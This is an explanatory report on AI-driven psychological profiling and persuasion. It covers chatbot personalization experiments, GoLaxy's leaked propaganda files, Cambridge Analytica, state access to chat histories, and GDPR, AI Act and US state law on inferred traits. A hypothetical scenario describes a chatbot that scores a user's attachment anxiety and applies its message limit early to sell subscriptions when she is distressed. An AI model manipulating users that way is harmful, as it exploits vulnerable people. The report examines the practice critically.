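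Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would voluntarily have long political conversations with an AI. An ad needs only a few seconds of attention, so profiles may be more useful to a retailer or propaganda operation that can't hold people's attention for longer.

The total also depends on who is affected. A few hundred extra sales of face cream do little harm, but Matz and colleagues mention that the same method could target casino ads at people whose traits are linked to gambling addiction. The average effect might be just as small, but nearly all the harm would fall on the people least able to resist. Tailoring can also do good on the same scale, for example by directing people with early signs of depression to professional help.

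### What short experiments can't show about a trusted assistant

Participants in these experiments talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes, usually about a topic they had not chosen, so none of the experiments resembles months of conversation with an assistant that someone relies on.

In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. Caffier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which personalized conversations with an AI weakened the beliefs of 2,190 conspiracy theorists by about 20%, an effect that lasted for two months. These experiments measured what remained after the persuasion stopped, whereas a personal assistant can return to a subject every week.

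The effect of personalization might build up over repeated conversations. If personalization adds 0.43 points per conversation, 40% of that gain remains after four weeks, and a person has one such conversation a week, the total gain would level off at about 2 points, where each week's new gain offsets the fading of earlier ones. That is nearly five times the effect of a single conversation but still modest. This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested.

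Tailored persuasion could work better when it comes from an AI assistant. After several months, an assistant has much more information about its user than the nine details used in the British experiments, and people may question its advice less once it has been right about things like taxes and recipes. It can also make a suggestion at a good moment, and because people come to it for recommendations, it doesn't have to interrupt them with an ad. Political campaigns have opponents who tailor their own messages, but nobody argues the other side in a private conversation with a chatbot.

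Tailored persuasion could become less effective with repetition, because people may grow tired of a recurring argument or notice that the assistant always recommends the same brand. Meguellati and colleagues cite research in which users often overlooked personalized ads in a chatbot's answers, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them. A company with millions of subscribers could lose many of them if they found out that its assistant was covertly trying to persuade them.

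To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that uses their profile to promote something or to the same assistant without the profile, then follow both groups for months. They would need to measure what people buy or do, because tailoring has often improved people's opinion of a message more than their willingness to pay. Companies that run chatbots could easily do this with their own users, but they have little reason to publish the results.

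### Attachment style is still untested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether tailoring a message to someone's attachment style makes it more persuasive. The closest research is on other questions. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) gives attachment styles to language models instead of people and evaluates the models as companions. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) reports interviews with seven students, three secure, three avoidant and one a mix of the two. Students with different styles felt safe expressing their feelings to an AI, but the study did not test persuasion.

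The idea of showing a paywall when an anxious user needs reassurance remains plausible but has no direct evidence behind it. The results for other traits offer little guidance, since matching messages to the trait worked fairly consistently for extraversion and openness but never for agreeableness. Matz and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may be easier to persuade whatever the message says.

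The same could be true of anxiously attached users, who tend to trust ChatGPT more. A company could then show its ordinary offer, without tailoring it, to the people most likely to accept it. An experiment that only compared tailored and generic messages would miss this.

A useful experiment would measure attachment with a questionnaire and randomly assign anxious, avoidant and secure people to different versions of the same offer. One version might promise constant support, another might stress independence and the right to cancel at any time, and a third might be neutral. If anxious people accepted all three more often than others did, they would be easier to persuade in general. If they responded especially well to the promise of support, the tailoring itself would be effective. Ethics boards would probably not approve a test that sells subscriptions to people in distress, but researchers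 could use a harmless goal, such as getting participants to call a friend.

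## GoLaxy and the use of profiles for propaganda

In the experiments on tailored messages, volunteers told the researchers about themselves. A government that wants to influence people abroad has to get this information some other way. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents in which GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, describes a system that gathers such information from social media.

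### What GoLaxy claims in the documents

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt, a link to 399 pages in Chinese, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and Benson have since made the files public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The leak apparently came from an employee who was angry about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times's *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the rest are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of the material is older than today's chatbots.

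GoLaxy openly sells software that tracks public opinion for Chinese companies and officials. In the documents, it also offers a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which collects posts, builds profiles of the people who wrote them and drafts messages that support the government's position. The company says it collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook.

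GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. All the members of Congress named in the files are Republicans, though The New York Times thinks the company probably collected data on Democrats too. The files also cover more than 5,000 accounts of people in Taiwan.

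Goldstein and Benson's essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), describes GoLaxy's profiles as "dynamic psychological profiles". According to the essay, GoLaxy fits its content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and AI personas can then talk to that person. But the documents contain no example of such a conversation and don't show how detailed the data on American politicians is.

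The only sorting scheme that outsiders have described in detail is political. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Taiwan's 2026 Local Elections Will be Key to PRC Cognitive Warfare*, GoLaxy went through 50,000 news items about Taiwan in one project and sorted the people in them into groups such as hardliners, moderates and swing voters. Politicians state such positions openly, so identifying them takes far less inference than estimating neuroticism. Published accounts of the files include no personality score for any named person and no test of whether such scores are accurate. Politicians' staff also write many of their posts, so a personality profile based on those posts might partly describe the staff.

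### What others have confirmed

Goldstein and Benson conclude that this kind of propaganda is already "operational". But in *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) cites research suggesting that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files are at an early stage, and writes that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. The table compares GoLaxy's main claims with evidence from outside the documents and the company's public response.

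| Claim in the documents | Outside evidence | GoLaxy's response |
|---|---|---|
| It works for Chinese intelligence and security agencies | Former US officials told The New York Times that American spy agencies had confirmed this. GoLaxy had also publicly listed security and military clients, according to Ohlberg | It is independent of any government body |
| It profiles American politicians | None beyond the files, which include names and photographs | It does not specially collect data on US officials |
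| It ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan | US officials support the general account, but it is unclear whether GoPro wrote or sent any messages | It did no such work |
| Its AI personas adapt to individuals | No published example | It has no bot network or psychological profiling tools |

GoLaxy's claim of independence is its least convincing denial. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, and Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of one of the academy's institutes. After The New York Times asked for comment, GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website.

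The claims about personas are harder to judge. The documents include descriptions of what the system can do, which a company has good reason to exaggerate to win customers. GoLaxy may well have used fake accounts to spread prepared messages without ever having a machine hold a conversation based on someone's psychological profile.

### New evidence in 2026

In January 2026, Taiwan's intelligence agency reported that Chinese authorities use technology companies to collect data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders, including their personal connections and views on China, and that the companies then aim propaganda at specific people (summarized in Taipei Times, 2026). According to California Insider's *China Employs Government-Civilian Partnership in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says*, the agency named GoLaxy as one of these companies. This supports the account in the leaked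 documents, but the agency represents one side of the conflict and may have relied partly on those documents.

Ohlberg places GoLaxy in a large, competitive industry. Chinese officials can damage their careers by letting online criticism get out of hand, and since a 2016 directive, government offices have had to respond to it quickly. Hospitals, courts and universities therefore buy monitoring software, and some of the companies that sell it now also work on foreign platforms. If GoLaxy closed, others could take over its work.

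OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a ban on ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a similar company, a private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments. The team posed as Americans who blamed data centers for high electricity prices. Most of its posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of a scale that measures the reach of such campaigns.

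### Facebook Likes and Cambridge Analytica

The idea of using online data to profile voters is older than GoLaxy. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. A simple statistical model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85 and gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.88, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness. The correlation for neuroticism was 0.30, too weak to predict any one user's score well.

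Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, wanted to use psychological profiles to influence American voters. The psychologist Aleksandr Kogan collected the data through a Facebook app in which people took a personality test. The app recorded their Likes and those of their friends, who had never agreed to this. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed data on up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica advertised that it had 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

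Regulators confirmed that data had been misused, but not that the profiling method was powerful. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users about what the app collected. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices, and Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £500,000. After examining Cambridge Analytica's records, the Commissioner reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods, that its own staff had doubted their accuracy, and that the figure of 5,000 data points may have been exaggerated. The models probably did much worse on new people than on the people whose data they were trained on.

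There are several reasons to doubt that the company changed many votes. Its executives conceded in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. Ted Cruz, whose campaign did use them, lost the Republican nomination to Trump. Nobody compared voters who saw the tailored ads with a random group who did not. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that ordinary campaign contact and advertising have, on average, about zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

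Much of what the public knows about GoLaxy's abilities comes from the company's own sales claims, as it did with Cambridge Analytica. But the Cambridge Analytica case shows that a method can violate the privacy of millions of people even if it doesn't work as advertised.

### What language models change

Kogan needed questionnaire answers from hundreds of thousands of people to train a model on Likes, but a propagandist using zero-shot prompting needs only the target's posts. The estimates may be poor, as they were for the single Facebook posts that Harbison and Goel tested. A politician with thousands of public posts or an activist who posts every day gives a model more text to analyze.

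Writing has also become much cheaper. In the 2017 Facebook campaigns, everyone in a group saw the same few ads. A model could instead read 5,000 words of a person's posts and write a 100-word reply for a third of a cent, assuming a price of 50 cents per million tokens (pieces of words, about four for every three words). A different message for each of the 5,000 profiled accounts in Taiwan would cost about $17.

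Ohlberg adds that Chinese companies have had trouble finding staff who write foreign languages well, and language models reduce this problem. Fluent writing may matter more for foreign propaganda than the profiles do. A message in natural Taiwanese Mandarin is harder to recognize as Chinese propaganda, whether or not it matches the reader's personality. In the British experiments, giving a chatbot personal data made it only slightly more persuasive.

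Other groups have shown interest in the same data. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that users linked to China asked ChatGPT for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. They may have wanted the data for targeting, but their requests don't prove it.

### Why the effect remains unknown

The campaigns in the files are weak evidence for GoLaxy's claim that its system "has already produced certain political effects". During China's Covid lockdowns, the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policy. The public still turned against the policy, and the government dropped it. Experts disagree about whether there was any effect on Taiwan's 2024 election. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), Beijing's main opponent there, won but was left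 in a weaker position than before.

Survey evidence is also inconclusive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) describes a phone survey by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies disinformation. People who got their news from influencers and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns often target, agreed more with rumors linked to China. But people who already distrust the DPP may prefer such sources, and the campaigns seek out those people. The institute also notes that Doublethink Lab has ties to the DPP.

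The effect of disinformation on the local elections of November 2026 is no clearer. Taiwan's intelligence agency counted more than 2.5 million false or disputed items from China in the first nine months of the year, according to Lee (2026), in *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*. It counted 2.3 million in all of 2025. The DPP lost in Taipei but claimed nine of the 22 cities and counties, compared with five in 2022, as Wu reported in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*. It might have won more without the disinformation, or the disinformation might have made no difference. Votes may also be the wrong measure, since Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, cites experts who believe that disinformation can damage trust in democracy without changing how people vote.

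American agencies did not measure the effect of foreign campaigns in 2024. They would have had to read Americans' social media posts, which officials thought would violate free speech rights, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. The platforms could measure the effect more easily by comparing users who happened to see a campaign's posts with similar users who did not.

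Profiles can also do harm without persuading anyone, because they can reveal who holds an opinion. According to the documents, GoLaxy searched 180,000 Twitter accounts for people involved in the debate over Hong Kong's 2020 national security law and identified thousands of participants and opinion leaders. If the police obtained such a list, the people on it could face arrest.

### If the source were private chats

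GoLaxy says it mainly uses publicly available data, and the sources described in the files are mostly social media posts. People write these posts for an audience and can leave out their doubts, illnesses and family problems. Chatbot users often discuss these things in their chats, and many of them never post about politics. A state with access to the chats could therefore profile people whom GoLaxy's data does not cover.

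It could also learn more about each of them. A public post may show that a civil servant opposes the government, while a chat may show that the same person is in debt, is hiding an affair or is looking for a way to emigrate. These facts are more useful for blackmail or recruitment than for advertising, and they can be used without any theory of personality. A chatbot's memory would make them easier to find.

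Such data could reach a state through a leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open. It held over a million log entries, including chat histories. Leaked data usually covers a limited period and becomes outdated, but nobody can take it back.

A state could also buy chats. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that a free browser extension with more than six million users had been copying users' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots and passing them to a data broker. The chatbot companies had not sold the chats, so their promises not to share them with advertisers could not prevent this. A buyer gets new conversations as long as the extension stays installed.

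A state would get the most information by demanding it directly from the chatbot company. It could ask for one person's complete history, with their name, phone number or payment details, or have the company search all users' conversations for a topic such as protests. A Chinese company would have difficulty refusing, since a 2017 law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Governments elsewhere can also order companies to hand over records, more easily in some countries than in others.

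*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines a second Chinese leak, of files from Geedge Networks, which sells internet censorship and monitoring technology to governments, including those of Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Geedge's researchers explored how language models could combine intercepted data, such as location histories, browsing and social contacts, to predict the next actions of people the state considers "harmful". A shortage of advanced chips seems to have slowed them, and it is unclear how well their system works.

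Even a very accurate system would mostly flag the wrong people, because few people organize protests. Suppose 1,000 of ten million citizens are planning a protest, and a system finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organizers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be planning a protest. A government that doesn't mind harassing innocent people could still use it. Benson and Goldstein warn that such errors can also make people afraid in their daily lives. People who expect the state to read their chats may stop asking about depression, religion or their rights.

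Encryption usually hides the text of a chat from someone who only taps the network, so a state would normally need access to the user's device, the user's account or the company itself to read it. A company can't hand over conversations it has deleted. But ChatGPT can remember a user's illness or find a conversation from last year only because OpenAI keeps the text in a form its systems can read.

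## How European and American law treats inferred traits

Privacy law limits intelligence agencies much less than it limits the companies that hold the chats. Suppose an American company runs a chatbot with users in Europe and California, and scores each user's attachment anxiety from 0 to 100 based on how they write. Anna, who once wrote that she missed her ex and couldn't sleep, scores 83. When a user with a score above 80 sounds upset late in the evening, the chatbot applies its message limit early and offers a subscription.

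### Whether the score is personal data

The main European law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since 2018 and also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information can meet this definition even if it is false or the person never stated it. The company stores Anna's score under her account, so the score is personal data.

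Court rulings mostly support treating inferred traits as personal data. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not personal data, although the facts in the file were. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because they express a judgement about the candidate. A score for attachment anxiety is much more like the examiner's comments than the legal analysis.

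The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, preferences or behavior. This definition covers a system that only learns from clicks which users should get an offer, but such a system is harder to challenge because it produces no score for users to see.

### Whether attachment anxiety is health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using especially sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Personality, loneliness and attachment are not on the list, so the company would need Anna's explicit consent for the score only if the score counted as health data. The company would argue that attachment anxiety is not an illness, since everyone falls somewhere on the scale.

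Data can be sensitive because of what someone could infer from it. In the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian institution objected to a law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data. The Court also refused to read the rule more narrowly for health data, which the regulation describes as data "concerning" health instead of "revealing" it. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* concludes that any data that may indirectly reveal someone's health status now falls under the prohibition on processing sensitive data.

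In 2024, the Court added that an inference doesn't have to be certain to fall under Article 9. It held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data even if the customer might be buying it for someone else. The company therefore can't avoid the rule just by pointing out that its scores are often wrong.

Still, a medicine is much more closely linked to an illness than emotion words are to a mental disorder. If every weak statistical link were enough, shopping lists and bedtimes would be health data too, and few companies could operate without constantly asking for explicit consent. No court seems to have decided whether a personality score counts as health data. The score alone probably doesn't, but it would if the company used it to identify users who might be depressed.

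The messages used to calculate the score are a bigger problem for the company than the score itself. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9's prohibition applies to the whole set. Anna's history mentions her insomnia, and many other users' histories mention diagnoses. A system that reads complete histories to calculate scores would have difficulty avoiding Article 9, even if attachment anxiety itself isn't sensitive data.

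### What Anna can demand

The GDPR gives Anna several rights, but they don't all reach the score.

| Right | What it does for Anna | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She can get a copy of the score | The company may withhold trade secrets |
| Correction | She can have a wrong score changed | It doesn't help if the score is right |
| Data portability | She can take the messages she wrote to another service | It covers only data she provided, so it leaves out the score |
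| Objection to direct marketing | The company must stop profiling her for marketing | She has to know about the profiling |
| Limits on automated decisions | She can ask for a person to review the decision and can contest it | It applies only to decisions with serious effects |

European regulators' guidance on the right of access explicitly includes inferred data, such as credit scores and the results of algorithms. Inferred data is harder to correct than to access. Anna could fill in the attachment questionnaire and send the company the result, but the company might reply that its score measures how she writes to a chatbot, not how she sees her relationships. The GDPR does not settle who would be right.

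Objecting is Anna's best option. The subscription offer is direct marketing in the ordinary sense, so she doesn't have to give a reason and the company can't weigh its own interests against hers. The company might claim, however, that the early message limit is a product feature and not marketing. In that case, it could continue if it showed compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, which would be hard for a practice that exploits distress.

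Article 22 limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A subscription offer would not normally have such effects, but according to the regulators' 2018 guidelines, targeted advertising can, depending partly on whether the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. One of their examples is a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees ads for high-interest loans. If the offers to Anna had such effects, the company would need her explicit consent, a contract that made the decision necessary, or a law that allowed it. Under the text reproduced in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, such decisions also may not be based on sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it because of a substantial public interest.

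Article 22 matters more in hiring, where a rejection clearly has serious effects. In 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a bank relies on heavily. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores applicants' personalities could be responsible under Article 22 even though the employer sends the rejection.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

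The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, restricts certain uses of AI whether or not they involve personal data. Its bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. One ban, which seems to fit Anna's case closely, covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm.

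However, it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The Act's examples of such a situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Anxious attachment doesn't fit any of these categories well, although some users who score high on it will also be teenagers or have a mental disorder that counts as a disability.

Another ban, on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, has no such list. A message limit that secretly depends on a user's distress could well be deceptive. Regulators would also have to show that it seriously impaired Anna's ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. A single $20 subscription wouldn't be enough, but the Act allows for harm that builds up over time, so a year of isolation and unwanted fees would make a stronger case. The Future of Privacy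 Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* describes how people who depend on a companion chatbot for emotional support may keep paying for it.

The ban on social scoring comes closest to naming psychological profiles. It covers the evaluation of people over time based on their social behavior or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". It applies only if the score leads to unfavorable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated setting. Anna's company evaluates her over time and treats her worse because of it, so a regulator could try arguing that the ban applies. That argument would be new, since the ban is best known for cases such as refusing someone a public service because of unrelated behavior.

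Older consumer law may be easier to use. Under a 2005 EU directive, a sales practice can be unlawfully aggressive if the trader exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that the company had a personality profile, only that it knew Anna was in distress and used this to influence her decision.

### Why the same inference is legal from text and illegal from a face

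The AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, including a ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But it defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. The article containing the ban doesn't use the word "biometric", but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines the ban has the same limit, so it covers systems that analyze how a person types but not those that analyze the content of written text.

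An employer in the EU therefore can't use software to judge from an applicant's face whether they are nervous, but can use it to estimate this from typed answers. If Anna talks to the chatbot and it detects distress in her tone of voice, the company has to tell her that it is recognizing emotions. It doesn't have to tell her if the chatbot detects the distress in her typed words. Lawmakers may have worried mostly about cameras and dubious claims to read faces, but language models have since made text a much richer source of information about emotions.

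The Act still covers text-based systems for hiring. It lists software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk, so its developers must test it for accuracy, check the training data for bias and make it possible for people to oversee it. A developer can normally avoid these duties by showing that the system does only a minor task and poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, so software that scores applicants' personalities is always high-risk.

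A profiling system counts as high-risk only if it is intended for one of the listed areas, such as hiring, education, credit or policing. Selling subscriptions is not among them. The rules for these areas were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027. For now, applicants in Europe mostly depend on the GDPR, anti-discrimination law and the bans that already apply.

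### California's rule on psychological trends

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Anna's rights there depend on her state. California's privacy law is more explicit about inferences than the GDPR. It lists them as personal information when a company uses them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends", predispositions, attitudes or abilities, among other things. A score for attachment anxiety fits this description closely.

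In 2022, California's attorney general confirmed that consumers who ask what a company knows about them are entitled to see its inferences about them, even if the company generated these itself or drew them from public records that the law doesn't otherwise cover. The company can keep its method secret, but it generally has to disclose the inferences.

Anna can find out about the score more easily than she can stop the company from using it. The right to correct wrong information covers everything a company holds about someone, but the right to deletion covers only information collected "from the consumer". Anna can have her messages deleted, but the company could argue that it created the score itself and may keep it. She can also forbid the company to sell the score or share it for advertising elsewhere, but that doesn't stop the chatbot from using it.

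She can limit the company's own use of her data only when the data is sensitive, such as information about her health. This again raises the question of whether attachment anxiety counts as health information, and there is less case law to help answer it. California's new rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, give people more control over decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care, but not over advertising.

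Washington State's 2023 health data law goes further. It covers information that a company infers about someone's health from other data, including through machine learning. The company would generally need Anna's consent to infer from her recipes and bedtimes that she might be depressed, unless it needed the information to provide a service she had requested. Anna could also sue if the company broke this law, whereas Californians can sue under their general privacy law only over certain data breaches.

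### State laws on chatbots

Several states have also passed laws for companion and mental health chatbots, mostly in response to suicides and harm to teenagers:

- **California:** Since January 2026, companion chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise. Operators need a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind minors to take a break every three hours.
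- **New York:** Since November 2025, operators of AI companions have had to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind all users that they are not talking to a person.
- **Utah:** Since May 2025, mental health chatbots have not been allowed to use what people type to choose ads or customize how ads are presented.
- **Illinois:** Since August 2025, therapists have not been allowed to let AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states.
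- **Washington:** From January 2027, companion chatbots will not be allowed to use manipulative techniques on minors, such as presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Utah's law is the closest to Anna's case, but it wouldn't help her. It covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, and it exempts ads for the chatbot itself. A company covered by the law couldn't use Anna's loneliness to sell her a dating app, but could use it to decide when to offer her a subscription to the chatbot. Washington's law would prohibit some such offers, but only to minors.

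The Illinois law's broad ban can also block good uses. A therapist there cannot use software to estimate a client's attachment style if this counts as detecting a mental state, even if the client wants to know. An ordinary chatbot that doesn't offer therapy can still make the same estimate to sell something.

The California and New York laws require companies to detect users at risk of suicide, so chatbots must make at least one psychological inference, but neither law requires companies to build a lasting profile.

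### When redacted or synthetic chats count as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so it wouldn't restrict what a company does with chats that no longer relate to an identifiable person. Removing names is rarely enough to make chats anonymous. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace the names, is normally still personal data, because whoever has the key can match the codes to the names.

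A 2025 ruling changed how this works for recipients. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) asked former shareholders and creditors for comments and sent some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte under codes. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court decided three things:

- Personal opinions always relate to their author, because they express that person's thinking.
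- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. It may not be for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it.
- The SRB had to tell people about the transfer anyway, because this duty depends on what the organization that collected the data could identify.

The case concerned a separate law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR uses identical definitions. A chatbot company that keeps the original chats would therefore still have to treat a redacted copy as personal data and tell users that it shares the copy. The GDPR might not apply to a buyer, but only if the buyer can't work out who wrote the chats. That is harder to claim for hundreds of conversations about someone's job, family and city than for a comment about bank shares.

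In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). As Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains, a dataset may count as anonymous if no unique combination of details belongs to one person, nobody can link a record to the same person's record elsewhere, and the data doesn't support specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) adds that data failing one of these tests could still be anonymous but needs further analysis. The table shows the probable results of these tests for the kinds of data that researchers have used for profiling.

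| Data | No unique combination | No linking | No conclusions about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted chat histories | Fails, since long histories are unique | Uncertain, depends on what else the person has posted | Fails, since a model can infer country and gender |
| Interviews with invented people | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Real posts rewritten by a model | Can fail, as with the twin sisters who became homeless | Can fail | Can fail |
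| Synthetic text with strong differential privacy | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |

If a dataset fails an anonymity test, its owner can still argue that nobody with access is reasonably likely to identify anyone. The EDPB warns that this approach can lead people to wrongly conclude that data is anonymous. It also does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equivalent to a legal ban. This weakens a common safeguard for donated chats, agreements by researchers not to profile anyone. Such agreements are still worth having, but they don't make the chats anonymous.

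Anonymizing personal data is itself a use of that data and needs a legal basis if it serves a new purpose. A hospital that wants to turn therapy sessions into synthetic ones would also need an Article 9 exception, even if the synthetic sessions were perfectly anonymous. Under the draft, data that is personal for a company is also personal for anyone who processes it on the company's behalf, so a company that hires a contractor to analyze its redacted chats can't claim that the contractor is outside the GDPR. The consultation on the draft ended on October 30, so the final version may differ.

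Training a classifier entirely on interviews with invented people may not involve any personal data, but the GDPR applies once the classifier scores Anna.

### The reform that is still pending

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act meant to cut companies' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission wanted to amend the GDPR so that data wouldn't necessarily count as personal for one organization just because another could identify the person. Regulators objected that this would greatly narrow the definition of personal data.

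EU governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymised data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In September, Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* on a draft under which such data would not be personal for an organization that can't identify the individual. That would put roughly the outcome of the SRB case into law.

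The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, suggested dropping an article that would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" when using personal data to develop and operate AI. It noted that regulators already accept this in principle and that a special rule for one technology would not suit the GDPR. The article returned in September, and the governments' October position includes it. The privacy group noyb (2026) calls the article "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, including the use of chats from many years ago.

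noyb campaigns against the change, and its reading is the most pessimistic one. The right to object would remain, so Anna could still stop profiling for marketing. But the company would no longer have to show that its interest in scoring her outweighed her privacy, if noyb is right, and most users never object to anything. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position in late October, and both institutions must approve the final text, so the current GDPR still applies.

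### Whether the law looks mainly at explicit identifiers

The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and the CJEU has extended the regulation's strictest rules to facts that someone could deduce. The AI Act doesn't depend on identifiers. Wang and colleagues therefore misdescribe the legal texts when they write that both laws "focus primarily on explicit PII" (personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses). California's law explicitly mentions psychological trends.

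The claim is more accurate about how the laws work in practice. Companies that remove names often treat the remaining data as anonymous, although it may not be under the EDPB's draft tests. Regulators can find a name in a database much more easily than a number that affects when a message limit appears. Data portability rules and California's right to deletion also treat what people provide differently from what companies infer.

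The larger gap is that European law protects someone's trade union membership more strictly than their fear of abandonment, though the fear is probably more useful for manipulating them. Lawmakers could add psychological traits to the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, but the category would be hard to limit. A music service might then need explicit consent to infer that someone prefers sad songs. A ban on using inferred emotional vulnerability to sell things would be narrower and wouldn't depend on whether attachment anxiety counts as health data.

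### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), two researchers at Oxford, proposed a more general solution in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argued that data protection law controls what companies collect much better than what they conclude, and called inferences "economy class" personal data because people have fewer rights over them. Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, which threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify:

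- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. Anna's company would fail on reliability, at least with the word counts that Wang and colleagues tested, which flag the wrong users more often than not. Its purpose would also be unacceptable, because increasing sales to people in distress does not justify estimating their fear of abandonment. A clinic that estimates attachment style for patients who asked for it would have a good purpose, but it would still have to show that its classifier works, which Soares and colleagues could not have done with nine test interviews.

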